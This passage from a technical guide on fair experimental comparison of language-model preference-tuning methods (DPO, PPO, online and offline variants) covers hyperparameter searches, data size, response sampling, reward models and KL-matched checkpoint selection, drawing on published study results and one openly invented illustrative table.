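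The same three changes made little difference in dialogue. On HH-RLHF, a set of human preferences about helpful and harmless answers, they raised the average score given by a separate reward model only from 0.706 to 0.718. When GPT-4 compared the tuned PPO model with the DPO model on 100 prompts, PPO had 42 wins, 28 ties and 30 losses. Human judges gave it 45 wins, 26 ties and 29 losses, but 100 prompts are too few to make a gap of this size convincing.

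Xu and colleagues ran a narrower search for DPO, fixing its learning rate at 10⁻⁶, varying the batch size and reporting the best result. In a separate test, they varied β from 0.05 to 0.2 for both DPO and PPO. PPO scored higher at every value, so β probably doesn't explain the gap, but the learning rate might. On CodeContest, a harder programming set, the DPO model solved no problems and wrote meaningless code, while the SFT model solved 15.2% and PPO 22.4%. A score of zero from a model that could program before DPO training suggests a failed run, so it is weak evidence of how well DPO can do on this task.

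### Repairing DPO, and giving PPO the same repairs

Xu and colleagues also tried to improve DPO by changing its starting model and its data. They used SafeRLHF, whose pairs have labels for both safety and helpfulness. The preferred response was the more helpful one if both were safe, and otherwise the safer one. The initial SFT model, a Llama 2 7B trained on the Alpaca instruction data, gave safe answers 41.6% of the time.

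The first repair was further SFT on the safe responses in SafeRLHF. The second removed pairs in which both responses were unsafe, and the third also removed pairs in which both were safe. Helpfulness in the table is a reward-model score relative to Beaver, a model released with the dataset.

| Training | DPO: safe answers | DPO: helpfulness | PPO: safe answers | PPO: helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
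| From the Alpaca SFT model | 55.4% | −4.19 | 99.5% | +1.69 |
| After further SFT on safe responses | 71.8% | −1.62 | 99.6% | +4.47 |
| Without pairs of two unsafe responses | 80.8% | +2.46 | 92.6% | +5.88 |
| Also without pairs of two safe responses | 95.8% | −2.86 | 94.9% | −8.04 |

Filtering made DPO much safer, but the last filter removed every pair that rewarded helpfulness among safe answers. Removing those pairs made PPO's helpfulness collapse, because a reward model trained only on safety gives high scores to refusals. With both filters, DPO beat PPO on safety and helpfulness, though the exact gaps are uncertain because the two arms may have started the filtered runs from different SFT models. The paper's main comparison is between DPO with both filters and PPO with neither, so it uses the safest offline version of DPO but not the most helpful one.

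A study should therefore tune the data filter separately for each arm, as it would any other setting, using a selection rule fixed in advance. Here the rule would have to specify how much helpfulness to give up for a one-percentage-point gain in safety.

Training on fresh samples made DPO even safer. After four rounds, each using the latest DPO model as the new reference, 99.9% of answers were safe, but helpfulness was −2.96, far below PPO's.

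The starting model had an equally large effect in programming. With CodeLlama 13B on APPS, DPO solved 0.24% of problems when it started from the pretrained model and 12.8% when it started from the SFT model. PPO solved 13.8% and 15.1% from the same two starting points. Skipping the SFT stage for both methods would therefore have lowered DPO's score far more than PPO's, even though both were treated the same.

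### Seventeen algorithms on equal grids

Spangher and colleagues compared 17 algorithms over more than 3,500 runs, giving each algorithm a fixed compute budget. After talking to the methods' designers, they chose three hyperparameters per algorithm and tried three values of each, which makes 27 combinations. The learning rate and the weight of the KL penalty were always two of the three hyperparameters, and the third depended on the algorithm.

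The table shows how far PPO fell behind. It reports how often a 7-billion-parameter Gemma model ranked each algorithm's responses above the SFT model's.

| Algorithm | Summarization | Dialogue |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 75% | 68% |
| REINFORCE with a baseline | 69% | 69% |
| DPO, online | 69% | 69% |
| REINFORCE | 64% | 67% |
| PPO | 58% | 59% |

The published settings show some problems with the search. DPO's best learning rate was 10⁻⁷, the lowest value in the grid, on all three tasks, and PPO's was the same on two of them, so better rates may well lie below the grid. Several algorithms have a best learning rate of 5 × 10⁻⁷, which isn't in the stated grid. The best DPO runs on summarization have β = 0, but in the standard DPO loss, β = 0 makes the loss log 2 for every pair and stops all learning. β must therefore do something else in these runs, so its value isn't safe to reuse in another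 codebase.

### Why the two studies rank PPO differently

The two studies differ most clearly in their DPO arms. Spangher and colleagues tested only online DPO, while Xu and colleagues' main DPO arm in dialogue learned from stored preference pairs. Online DPO is a stronger baseline. When Xu and colleagues trained DPO on its own labelled samples, its reward on HH-RLHF rose from 0.611 to 0.678, closing about 63% of the gap to PPO's 0.718.

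PPO's hyperparameter search also differed between the studies. In the large benchmark, the third hyperparameter searched for PPO was the sampling temperature, which controls how random its responses are. The grid didn't vary advantage normalization, batch size or a moving reference. This omission would be a natural explanation for PPO's poor rank if the tasks had been programming problems. It's a weaker explanation for dialogue, because PPO reached 0.706 on HH-RLHF without any of the three changes, already above online DPO's 0.678.

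A grid of 27 runs also covers less of a method that has more settings. If DPO has three settings that matter and PPO has six, and each setting takes three values, 27 runs try every combination for DPO but under 4% of the 729 combinations for PPO. Spangher and colleagues acknowledge that concentrating on a single algorithm might have given better results than their broad survey. Their ranking is useful to a team that can do a few dozen runs and wants to know what results it will probably get. The 2024 experiments come closer to showing how well PPO can perform after specialists have worked on it, but they don't show the same for DPO.

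The two studies also differ in model size, tasks and code. Xu and colleagues used a PPO learning rate of 10⁻⁵, which the other study tried but never selected. Settings found in one codebase can be wrong by a factor of 100 in another.

### Recipes that leave out a setting

A method can also look weak because its standard recipe lacks something that its rivals have. Gorbatovski, Shaposhnikov and colleagues (2026), in *The Differences Between Direct Alignment Algorithms are a Blur*, tested this on eight losses that learn directly from stored preference pairs. Two of them, ORPO and ASFT, normally combine SFT and preference learning in one stage. Both start from the pretrained model and add a preference term to the SFT loss. In place of DPO's ratio to a reference model, they score a response by its log-odds,

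s(y) = log [p(y) / (1 − p(y))]

where p(y) is the response's probability, averaged geometrically over its tokens. They have no β.

The researchers moved SFT into a separate first stage and then trained on the preference term alone. The table gives win rates on AlpacaEval 2, a chat benchmark, adjusted for response length. The base model is Llama 3.1 8B.

| Loss | One stage | SFT, then the combined loss | SFT, then the preference term alone |
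|---|---|---|---|
| ORPO | 14.8 | 13.4 | 24.1 |
| ASFT | 14.5 | 11.4 | 16.4 |
| DPO | | | 23.4 |

ORPO trails DPO by 8.6 points under its usual recipe but matches it after the change. A larger hyperparameter search can't explain the improvement, since the new versions were tuned over only three learning rates, while the one-stage versions were tuned over a grid of three learning rates, four weights and two training lengths.

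Gorbatovski and colleagues then multiplied the log-odds by a tunable β, so that ORPO's preference term became −log σ(β[s(y⁺) − s(y⁻)]). The original method corresponds to β = 1. They tried at least six values of β and four learning rates for every loss. On Reddit summarization with a 3-billion-parameter model, tuning β raised ORPO's win rate by 7.0 points and ASFT's by 43.4. After tuning, all eight losses had win rates between 87.2% and 92.6%, with ASFT's the lowest. A study that kept β = 1 would have reported a win rate of about 44% for ASFT, less than half of DPO's.

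Tuning didn't remove every difference between methods. With 7- and 8-billion-parameter models on general instructions, losses that depend on the gap between the two responses' scores, such as DPO and ORPO, beat losses that push each score up or down separately, such as ASFT. At 8 billion parameters, this held even when averaging each method's three best configurations, so the result doesn't depend on one lucky run per method. Differences within the better group were small, which fits Li's finding that no DPO variant significantly beat plain DPO. These are peak scores from a sweep, so each is partly luck, but with searches of equal size, every method benefits from luck roughly equally.

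### The Apertus sweeps

Xu, Turki and colleagues (2026) give the most detailed recent record of DPO tuning in *Apertus v1.5 Technical Report*, which describes a family of open models from Swiss public institutions. They began with 60 runs of standard DPO on an 8-billion-parameter SFT model, combining four learning rates, five values of β and three batch sizes, and ranked the runs by their average score on 16 benchmarks.

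The best run used β = 0.05 and a learning rate of 5 × 10⁻⁷, and improved on the SFT model by 4.1 points. The ten best runs scored within half a point of one another and included all three batch sizes. For this loss, a rough search was enough, as long as β stayed below 0.5 and the learning rate was near the top of its range.

An average can hide large differences, though. Among those ten runs, the AlpacaEval score ranged from 31.4 to 44.4. The run with the highest score used β = 0.01 and ranked fourth on the average. A study that reports win rates should therefore tune on win rates, or its baseline may use settings chosen for another purpose.

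The next sweep tested length-normalized DPO, which divides each log-ratio by the number of tokens in the response. The table shows the change in the benchmark average relative to the SFT model. A dash marks a combination the researchers didn't run.

| β | Learning rate 10⁻⁸ | 10⁻⁷ | 5 × 10⁻⁷ | 10⁻⁶ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | +0.2 | +1.6 | no gain | no gain |
| 2.5 | 0.0 | +3.2 | no gain | no gain |
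| 5 | no gain | +4.1 | +2.5 | no gain |
| 25 | 0.0 | +3.5 | +5.1 | +5.5 |
| 50 | – | +2.6 | +3.8 | +4.4 |
| 100 | – | +1.5 | +2.5 | +3.2 |

The best learning rate depends on β. Suppose a researcher tunes length-normalized DPO by fixing the learning rate at 10⁻⁷ and varying β. The best β is 5, with a gain of 4.1. Tuning the learning rate at β = 5 gives 10⁻⁷ again, so the search stops. Standard DPO also gained 4.1, so the researcher would conclude that length normalization makes no difference. But searching both settings together finds a gain of 5.5, with fewer runs than standard DPO had.

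The two losses also need very different values of β, 25 for one and 0.05 for the other, largely because the first divides by response length. For a response of 250 tokens, this turns a β of 25 into an effective 0.1. Using the same β for both would severely handicap one of them, even though it looks fair.

Online DPO shows how a learning rate can decide the winner. From a later 8-billion-parameter checkpoint, offline DPO gained 3.7 points. Online DPO gained 3.3 at a learning rate of 10⁻⁶, 4.4 at 5 × 10⁻⁶ and 3.2 at 10⁻⁵. It wins at one of the three and loses at the other two. The offline arm had only the setting carried over from the earlier model, but a check at five times that learning rate on another checkpoint barely changed its average. (Because of a bug, the "online" samples in this sweep all came from the starting policy.)

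Settings didn't transfer reliably to a larger model either. On the 70-billion-parameter SFT model, the online settings that had worked best at 8 billion cut the average response from 280 to 160 tokens and the coding score from 60.5 to 44.3. The overall average score still rose, from 46.3 to 47.6, so someone checking only that score could have missed the drop in coding. A learning rate of 2 × 10⁻⁶ with β = 0.25 kept the coding score at 60.0 and raised the overall average to 49.1.

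Xu, Turki and colleagues also kept some benchmarks out of development, which shows how well their choices held up.

| Training from the same 8B checkpoint | Gain on development benchmarks | Gain on held-out benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| Offline DPO | +2.6 | +1.5 |
| Online DPO | +3.2 | +2.7 |
| Offline, then online | +4.0 | +4.2 |
| Mixture of both | +4.1 | +4.5 |

The methods ranked in the same order on the held-out benchmarks, although offline DPO's gain shrank by over a third. There were only six held-out benchmarks, and one of them, GSM8K-Platinum, is a corrected version of a development benchmark, so the two sets are not fully separate. When the team repeated the comparison on its final SFT checkpoints, online DPO matched the mixture, and the team released the 8-billion-parameter model with online DPO alone.

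### Weak baselines in 2026 papers

Library defaults remain common. In *Pref-CTRL*, Ashrafi, Jauregi Unanue and Piccardi (2026) propose a way to steer a frozen model while it generates text. They chose their method's step size and number of steps from validation results and later checked neighbouring values. For DPO they list a single configuration, with all other settings left at the defaults of TRL, a popular training library. Even so, DPO had the higher win rate in 10 of 12 comparisons with the full version of their method. Their main result, an improvement over an earlier steering method, doesn't depend on DPO, which they present only as a distant comparison. But their conclusion that the new method matches a strong DPO baseline would require a tuned DPO baseline.

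In other papers, the reported scores give reason to doubt the comparison. *A Regret Minimization Framework on Preference Learning in Large Language Models* (Kim, Cho and colleagues, 2026) compares a new loss, RePO, with DPO and several variants. In the main results for a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model, DPO scores 56.7 on the MATH benchmark, below the model's score of 61.2 before training. In a later table, DPO scores 63.7 with the same model and benchmark. RePO scores 65.5 in both tables, so its lead over DPO is about 9 points in the first and about 2 in the second.

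DPO also lowered Llama 3.1 8B Instruct's scores on all five mathematics benchmarks in the same paper. The preference pairs came from other models, which could explain the drop. But a small enough learning rate leaves a model almost unchanged, as the first column of the Apertus table shows, so a search that includes low enough rates should find a setting that at least roughly matches the starting model. When a baseline finishes well below its starting point, a reader should ask how low the learning rates went and what criterion the researchers used to choose among them.

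### What to search and what to report

If each arm gets 12 runs, a reasonable first grid is four learning rates by three values of β or the KL coefficient. For offline DPO at around 8 billion parameters, the Apertus results suggest learning rates from 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ and β from 0.01 to 0.1, or from 5 to 50 with length normalization. Online DPO did best at a higher learning rate, 5 × 10⁻⁶. PPO needs a wider range of learning rates, from 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁵, because published values vary so much.

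| Method | Search | Choose once and report |
|---|---|---|
| SFT | Learning rate, epochs | Batch size, source of the responses |
| Reward model | Learning rate, epochs | Starting model, accuracy on held-out pairs, any rescaling of scores |
| Offline DPO | Learning rate and β together, epochs | Starting and reference models, length normalization, data filters, batch size |
| Online DPO | Learning rate and β together, samples per prompt | Source of labels, sampling temperature, how often new samples replace old ones |
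| PPO | Policy learning rate, KL coefficient, batch size | Advantage normalization, fixed or moving reference, value-model learning rate, clipping range, sampling temperature |
| RLOO and GRPO | Learning rate, KL coefficient, responses per prompt | Batch size, reward scaling, clipping range |

For every arm, the paper should also give:

- the full grid and the number of runs, including those that crashed
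- the prompts, judge and metric behind the choice of settings
- the chosen values, with a wider search if any of them lies at the edge of its range
- the best, third-best and median validation scores
- any setting carried over from another paper, codebase or model size
- test scores from new runs of the chosen setting, with seeds that played no part in the search

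## How much preference data to use and where it comes from

The example study trains on 20,000 preference pairs, and its online arms draw four new responses to each prompt. Papers call both quantities the number of samples, and some also use that phrase for the number of responses used only to compute a reward baseline. A claim that "more samples" helped is hard to interpret unless the reader knows which quantity increased.

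| Quantity | What a larger number can change |
|---|---|
| Preference pairs | How much evidence the method gets about which responses are better |
| Responses per prompt | How good the chosen response is, how bad the rejected one is, and how precisely RLOO and GRPO estimate a prompt's average reward |
| Baseline responses, sampled from the reference model before training | How precisely researchers can compare a new response's reward with the reference model's usual reward |

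Only additional preference pairs add new judgements. A reward model can score 200 responses to a prompt as easily as four, but what it has learned about preferences comes from the pairs it was trained on.

Even the number of pairs can be misleading, because several pairs may share a prompt. *An Empirical Study of SFT-DPO Interaction and Parameterization in Small Language Models* (2026) gives a small example from sonnet writing, where DPO on 97 pairs raised a text-overlap score by 0.19 over SFT, while 325 pairs built from only 65 prompts gave no gain. The differences are too small to prove much, but a paper should still report the number of prompts and pairs separately.

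### Measuring the effect of data size

A data-size curve plots a method's score against the number of preference pairs. Sizes that grow by a constant factor, such as 1,000, 4,000, 16,000 and 64,000, cover a wide range with few runs. The subsets should be nested, so that the 4,000 pairs include the 1,000. Otherwise, an unusually good sample at one size could look like an effect of size. A single nested series depends on which pairs came first, so each seed should reshuffle the prompts and build its own series. The PPO arm also needs a new reward model for each subset, trained only on that subset's pairs.

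More data usually means more training steps as well. At a batch size of 32, one epoch takes 31 steps on 1,000 pairs and 2,000 steps on 64,000. If the larger run wins, the extra updates alone might explain it. The control is to train on the smaller subsets for several epochs:

| Pairs | 125 steps | 500 steps | 2,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 4 epochs | 16 epochs | 64 epochs |
| 4,000 | 1 epoch | 4 epochs | 16 epochs |
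| 16,000 | | 1 epoch | 4 epochs |
| 64,000 | | | 1 epoch |

Moving down a column adds pairs at a fixed number of steps, and moving along a row adds steps on the same pairs. Filling the empty cells would add nothing, since a run on 64,000 pairs that stops after 125 steps has seen only 4,000 of them. Each filled cell needs its own run rather than a checkpoint from a longer one, because the learning rate at step 125 of a 2,000-step run has usually not decayed yet. With three seeds, the grid takes 27 runs per method.

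Yu, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *LIONs*, ran a grid of this kind with DPO on a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model. They drew 1,000, 10,000 and 100,000 pairs at random from a pool of 264,000 and varied the number of training steps at each size. Training longer on a fixed set of pairs soon stopped improving scores and sometimes lowered them, while with more pairs, scores rose for longer and levelled off higher.

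The best β stayed roughly the same across dataset sizes, so a team can tune it on a subset. The subset can't be too small, because with 1,000 pairs the runs barely differed across values of β. Yu and colleagues used the same learning rate at every size, but a short run may well need a higher one, so the learning rate is worth tuning at both the smallest and largest sizes.

### What happens to SFT and DPO as pairs increase

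*A Deep Dive into the Trade-Offs of Parameter-Efficient Preference Alignment Techniques* (2024), an early study of this question, trained 7-billion-parameter Mistral models with SFT and DPO, using five seeds and updating only small added matrices instead of all the weights. It measured performance at several points during training and took the number of examples used up to each point as the dataset size. Data and steps therefore grew together, up to 700 steps of 16 examples, so the results don't separate the effect of more data from the effect of more training.

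Its results depended mostly on the starting model. More SFT tended to make the instruction-tuned model worse on general tasks, while DPO improved it or left it about the same. DPO on pairs about helpfulness lowered the pretrained model's score for non-toxic output, where higher is better, from 1.3 to −9.4. DPO on pairs about harmlessness raised the instruction-tuned model's score from 1.3 to 3.5. If performance falls as data is added in such a study, the cause may therefore be a missing SFT stage rather than too much data.

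In over 1,000 runs, Raghavendra, Kang and Ritter (2025, *Balancing the Budget*) split data budgets of 100 to 20,000 examples between SFT examples and preference pairs. They started from pretrained models of up to 8 billion parameters and trained on the SFT share first. The tasks were summarization, helpfulness, instruction following and school mathematics.

With fewer than about 1,000 examples, using them all for SFT worked best. At larger budgets, using a growing share for preference pairs worked better. On three of the four tasks, 5,000 examples with a quarter used for SFT matched 20,000 with three quarters used for SFT. But skipping SFT entirely hurt results, especially in mathematics, where the pretrained models often answered without showing any working. Moving less than a tenth of the budget to SFT improved results on tests such as GSM8K by 15–20%.

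Every run lasted two epochs, so this study also confounds the amount of data with the number of training steps. At a batch size of 32, DPO on 500 pairs would make only 31 updates. SFT's lead at small budgets may partly come from DPO having too few updates to change the model much. The result is still useful to someone who plans to train for two epochs, but it doesn't establish that 500 pairs contain too little information for DPO.

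Counting examples also ignores their cost. For mathematics, Raghavendra and colleagues paid $0.0023 for each SFT example generated with GPT-4o and $0.0011 for each preference label, so 1,000 demonstrations cost as much as about 2,100 labels. The ratio will be different for human demonstrations and judgements, and the methods could rank differently if results are plotted against money instead of the number of examples.

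### When fewer pairs do better

Ivison and colleagues found that a small preference dataset can match a much larger one. Pairs within a dataset also vary in value, and removing some can raise the score.

Diwan, Ergen and colleagues (2025), in *Clear Preferences Leave Traces*, filtered the 64,000 pairs of UltraFeedback using only the reference model. They divided each response's log-probability by its length in tokens and kept a pair if the two values differed by more than a threshold, regardless of which response the reference model favoured. Pairs with large differences also tended to have larger gaps in GPT-4 quality scores.

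A Llama 3 8B model trained on 31% of the preference pairs scored 7.80 out of 10 on MT-Bench, a chat benchmark graded by GPT-4, compared with 7.40 when trained on the full set. Mistral 7B did best with 70% of the pairs, scoring 7.13 compared with 6.96 for the full set, and stricter filters lost nearly all of that gain.

These experiments lack a comparison run trained on a random subset the same size as the filtered set. If every run lasted the same number of epochs, the filtered runs also made fewer updates, which might have helped regardless of which pairs were kept. The benchmark is also a weak measure. In *Reward-aware Preference Optimization* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), MT-Bench scores fluctuated during training with no clear trend, while the reward being optimized rose steadily.

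Yu and colleagues did include a random subset in their comparison. They cut their pool to 10,000 pairs with several published methods that select for length, quality or variety, and most of these failed to beat random selection. Only their own heuristic, based on the quality of the chosen response and the quality gap between it and the rejected one, was competitive with random selection on both benchmarks. A random subset of 100,000 pairs beat every filtered set. These results don't contradict those of Diwan and colleagues, whose filters kept far more than the roughly 4% kept here, because removing the least informative half of a dataset may help even if removing 96% doesn't.

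Holding the dataset size fixed avoids this trade-off. *AIR* (2025) trained a Tülu 3 SFT model with DPO on 14,000 pairs each time and changed only how it built the pairs. Better labelling, response pairs and prompts together raised the average benchmark score by 5.3 points. Scoring each response separately, instead of judging two together, contributed 1.8 points, and choosing responses with higher absolute scores contributed another 1.6. Effects of that size could easily obscure the difference between two losses.

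### Responses per prompt

Sun and colleagues tested whether more responses per prompt help when the loss uses all of them. Their method, RPO, trains the policy's implicit rewards to match a reward model's scores. With two responses, it matches the difference between their scores, and with four, it matches all four scores up to a constant. They kept 120,000 prompts fixed, started from Llama 3 models and used a 340-billion-parameter reward model as the ground-truth judge. The table gives win rates against the SFT model for two measures of the mismatch between the implicit rewards and the reward model's scores.

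| Model | Mismatch measure | Two responses | Four responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8B | KL divergence | 69.1% | 70.2% |
| 8B | Squared error | 63.3% | 60.1% |
| 70B | KL divergence | 78.7% | 77.1% |
| 70B | Squared error | 72.1% | 76.1% |

Scores rise in two rows and fall in two, so doubling the responses had no consistent effect. The 8-billion-parameter rows average three runs, but each 70-billion-parameter row is a single run, and the 4-point rise at that size disappears on a second set of prompts. Extra responses might matter more to a team with only a few thousand prompts, but this experiment didn't test that.

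DPO on fresh samples usually keeps only two responses per prompt, so the number generated affects which pair it trains on. In *Finding the Sweet Spot*, Xiao, Ye and colleagues (2025) used the standard pair, the responses with the highest and lowest reward, and increased the number generated per prompt from 5 to 200. Performance on AlpacaEval 2 didn't reliably improve and often fell.

The size of the reward gap within each pair helps explain this. If the rewards for a prompt follow a normal distribution, the best and worst of five responses differ by 2.3 standard deviations on average, and the best and worst of 200 differ by 5.5. With a gap that large, the rejected response may be obviously flawed, and the policy learns little from avoiding something it almost never writes. Training on the best and worst of 200 also gave the lowest training loss of the six selections that Xiao and colleagues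 tracked, which is consistent with the task being too easy.

They then picked seven responses per prompt: the best, the worst, and the ones closest to the mean and to one and two standard deviations above and below it. Seven responses make 21 kinds of pair, and they trained a DPO model on each kind from each of four starting models. The best results generally came from pairing a response two standard deviations above the mean with one two below. For Llama 3 8B Instruct, this gave a length-adjusted win rate of 48.2%, about 3 points above the usual method. Pairs with a small gap did badly, with a win rate of 34.6% when the rejected response was only one standard deviation below the chosen one.

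Finding that pair among 200 responses takes 408 passes by the earlier count, compared with 18 for the best and worst of five. As a shortcut, Xiao and colleagues suggest choosing the best of all the responses and rejecting the worst of five picked at random. They describe the worst of five as approximating two standard deviations below the mean, but on a bell curve it averages only 1.2 below, and reaching 2 would take about 27 responses. The shortcut still worked better as the number of responses grew, up to a point, so the rejected response's exact position probably matters less than keeping it away from the extreme.

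The description "online DPO with 25 responses per prompt" is incomplete without the rule for selecting which responses to compare. Changing that rule can affect results as much as switching algorithms. A researcher who increases the number of responses without changing the rule may wrongly conclude that more sampling doesn't help.

### Why fresh responses beat stored ones

Online training often does better than offline training, as Swamy and colleagues found with DPO. Yu and colleagues took a model trained on 10,000 stored pairs and trained it on another 10,000 pairs of fresh responses. Its win rate on a chat benchmark rose from 12.7% to 14.6%, close to the 14.9% from training on 100,000 stored pairs. But a ready-made ranking model labelled the fresh pairs, so the additional training also benefited from preference data outside the study.

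When both arms start from the same labelled pairs, the online arm's advantage is harder to explain. Its reward model was trained only on those pairs, so it can't contain more information about people's preferences than they do. Tang, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms*, designed experiments to find where the advantage comes from.

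They first trained an 11-billion-parameter "golden" preference model, which takes two responses and predicts the better one. It stood in for human judges and relabelled the original pairs, and both arms learned from the new labels. The offline arm trained a 770-million-parameter policy on the pairs. The online arm trained a second preference model of the same size on them, then used it to label fresh responses from the policy. Both arms used IPO, a relative of DPO that replaces the logistic loss with a squared error, so they differed in the source of their responses and labels, not in the loss. The golden model judged the results on 2,048 prompts.

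Online training beat offline training on all four tasks (summarization, helpfulness, harmlessness and Chatbot Arena conversations), both at equal KL divergence from the SFT model and when comparing best checkpoints. Too little offline tuning doesn't explain the difference, because the offline results came from a sweep over learning rates, β and training length, while online training used a single setting. Tang and colleagues then tested five possible explanations.

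| Possible explanation | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Online data cover a wider range of responses | Save every pair from an online run, shuffle them and train offline | Little improvement, except on Chatbot Arena |
| The stored responses are too poor | Train offline on pairs written by the finished online policy | Only slightly better than the SFT model |
| The online arm has a better classifier of preferences | Compare classification accuracy with win rate | The preference model was more accurate, but a policy's accuracy hardly predicted its win rate |
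| The loss suits online data | Use SFT on the better response of each pair, online and offline | The gap remained, except on Chatbot Arena |
| The policy is too small | Train policies of 3 and 11 billion parameters | The gap narrowed slowly but remained |

The shuffling test is the most informative. Without shuffling, offline training on the saved pairs would exactly repeat the online run, because it would make the same updates in the same order. Heavy shuffling hurt performance, though light shuffling did not. Performance depended on each pair arriving while the policy still generated similar responses.

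The explanation doesn't hold for every loss. When Tang and colleagues ran SFT on the better response in each pair, training on the shuffled data matched online training. A wider range of responses may therefore be enough for SFT, while methods that push down a rejected response depend more on timing.

A last experiment varied the source of the stored pairs. Pairs worked better when at least one response came from the SFT model than when both came from later policies, even if one of those policies was clearly better than the other. This fits Swamy and colleagues' finding that online DPO lost most of its advantage once the stored responses came from the SFT model. A team that can't train online can still sample its stored responses from its own SFT model.

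### The case for the explicit reward model

*Towards Bridging the Gap Between Offline and Iterative Alignment via Preference Distillation* (Zhang, Zhou and Cai, 2026) argues that earlier work overlooked the reward model's quality. Tang and colleagues had shown that a policy's accuracy as a classifier doesn't predict how well it writes, but they hadn't tested what happens when a less accurate model labels the online data.

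Zhang and colleagues relabelled single-turn conversations from HH-RLHF with a 7-billion-parameter golden reward model, using only 4,700 prompts for training. From the same 2.8-billion-parameter SFT model, they trained offline DPO and iterative DPO, which refreshes its data three times. In each round, they sampled eight responses to each of a third of the prompts and kept the best and worst. One version ranked the responses with an explicit reward model the same size as the policy, and the other used DPO's implicit reward. They scored each model by averaging its win rates against the SFT model's responses and the dataset's chosen responses.

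| Training | Average win rate |
|---|---|
| Offline DPO | 63.3% |
| Iterative DPO, implicit reward | 66.8% |
| Iterative DPO, explicit reward model | 72.7% |

Fresh responses account for 3.5 points of the 9.4-point gap, and switching to the explicit reward model adds the other 5.9.

A further test by Zhang and colleagues suggests why the explicit reward model does better. They randomized the training labels and trained both kinds of model for three epochs. DPO memorized the labels almost perfectly, while the explicit model's loss stayed at chance level. DPO's implicit reward depends on the probability of every token, so it can fit noise far more easily than a single output score can. In the step control described above, training DPO on 1,000 pairs for 64 epochs may therefore mostly measure memorization.

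They then used the explicit model to improve offline DPO. Their method, DP3O, keeps the stored responses but mixes the original label with the reward model's probability p that the chosen response is better. With weight α on the original label, the target is t = α + (1 − α)p, and the loss is

−t log σ(m) − (1 − t) log σ(−m)

where m is the margin between the implicit rewards. If p is 0.7 and α is 0, the loss is lowest at m = log(0.7/0.3) = 0.85. Ordinary DPO sets t to 1 and keeps pushing the margin up without limit. DP3O raised the average win rate to 68.0% without any fresh responses.

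### Weighing the two explanations

The two studies vary different things. In Tang and colleagues' shuffling test, an explicit preference model had labelled all the data in both arms, so a better source of labels can't explain why the offline arm still did worse on most tasks. In Zhang and colleagues' test, both iterative arms had fresh responses, and the source of the labels still made a difference of 5.9 points.

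Zhang and colleagues also ran iterative training with DP3O's loss, and their results can be arranged to show both effects together.

| | Without an explicit reward model | With one, using its probabilities |
|---|---|---|
| Stored responses | 63.3% | 68.0% |
| Fresh responses | 66.8% | 74.3% |

The explicit reward model adds 4.7 points with stored responses and 7.5 with fresh ones. Fresh responses add 3.5 points without the reward model and 6.3 with it. In these results, the reward model matters somewhat more than fresh responses, but each adds more when combined with the other. Part of the reward model's contribution comes from using probabilities instead of fixed labels, since iterative training with fixed labels reached 72.7%.

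The exact proportions may not be reliable. The golden model and the explicit reward model both give a single score per response, and this shared form may have favoured the explicit model. All the policies used the same learning rate and β, with about 73 updates each, but online DPO did best at a higher learning rate in the Apertus sweeps. The tables give no spread across seeds. Zhang and colleagues accept that fresh data are probably part of the explanation.

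When they flipped 30% of the labels, iterative DPO still beat offline DPO, by 54.4% to 49.1%. When they flipped 45%, iterative DPO fell to 11.3%, while offline DPO scored 37.6%. With 45% of the labels wrong, the reward model's accuracy is close to chance, and each round of iterative DPO trains the policy on the reward model's errors.

Sun and colleagues saw a similar reversal without adding noise. With the true judge scoring fresh responses, their best online method won 78.6% of comparisons with the 8-billion-parameter SFT model, and offline DPO won 70.5%. When they replaced the judge with a reward model trained on the preference pairs, the online method won only 57.3%. Their offline data came from the SFT model, so offline DPO already had the kind of stored responses that Tang and colleagues found most useful.

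Fresh responses therefore seem to help only to the extent that the model labels them correctly, and its accuracy can change during a run. Tang and colleagues found that their preference model became less accurate as the policy moved away from the data the preference model had learned from. Accuracy on held-out stored pairs does not measure this decline, so an online study should also have its judge label a few hundred pairs of the policy's responses at the start and end of training, and report how often the reward model agrees with the judge.

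The example study can separate the two effects by adding an arm that runs DPO on the 20,000 stored pairs, with the shared reward model's probabilities as labels. This arm takes about 320,000 passes, including 40,000 to score the pairs. Comparing it with ordinary DPO measures the effect of the reward model. Comparing it with DPO on fresh samples measures the effect of the new responses, provided that the fresh-sample arm also uses probabilities as labels.

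## Choosing checkpoints at equal distance from the reference model

Two arms have usually moved different distances from the reference model by the end of training, even if they took the same number of steps. One may have barely moved and still be improving, while the other may be overoptimized, meaning that its reward model score kept rising after the real quality of its responses began to fall. Comparing final checkpoints therefore partly measures when each run happened to stop.

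The remedy is to save checkpoints throughout every run, measure each one's quality and its KL divergence from the reference model, and compare the methods' curves of quality against KL. Tang and colleagues did this when they compared online with offline training at equal KL.

### An example in which the ranking flips

The numbers below are invented. They give win rates against the SFT model for two arms of the example study, each trained for 625 steps. KL is in nats (natural-log units).

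| Step | DPO: KL | DPO: win rate | PPO: KL | PPO: win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 125 | 2 | 53% | 0.5 | 52% |
| 250 | 5 | 57% | 1 | 54% |
| 375 | 9 | 61% | 2 | 57% |
| 500 | 14 | 63% | 3.5 | 59% |
| 625 | 20 | 62% | 5 | 61% |

DPO has a higher win rate than PPO at every training step, but PPO is ahead at equal KL from the reference model, by 57% to 53% at 2 nats and by 61% to 57% at 5 nats.

A team that can train for only 625 steps and doesn't mind how far the model moves from the reference should choose DPO and use the checkpoint from step 500. A team that wants to keep the reference model's other abilities has a reason to prefer PPO, because KL roughly indicates how much of those abilities the model may lose. The table doesn't show which method has the higher peak, since PPO was still improving when training stopped. The study should continue the PPO run until its win rate levels off.

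### Estimating KL from samples

The KL divergence averages over every possible response, so nobody can compute it exactly for a language model. The standard estimate samples N responses from the policy and averages the difference in log-probability:

KL ≈ (1/N) Σᵢ [log π(yᵢ|xᵢ) − log π_ref(yᵢ|xᵢ)]

A response with a log-probability of −120 under the policy and −128 under the reference contributes 8 nats to the KL estimate, and one with −95 and −94 contributes −1. The true KL is never negative, but an estimate from a few samples can be.

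Each log-probability here is a sum over the whole response. Training logs often contain a per-token average instead, and an average of 0.02 nats per token is 6 nats over a 300-token response. The samples must come from the policy's own distribution, at temperature 1 and without discarding unlikely tokens. Otherwise the estimate doesn't correctly measure the distance from the reference model for either the policy or the model that users see.

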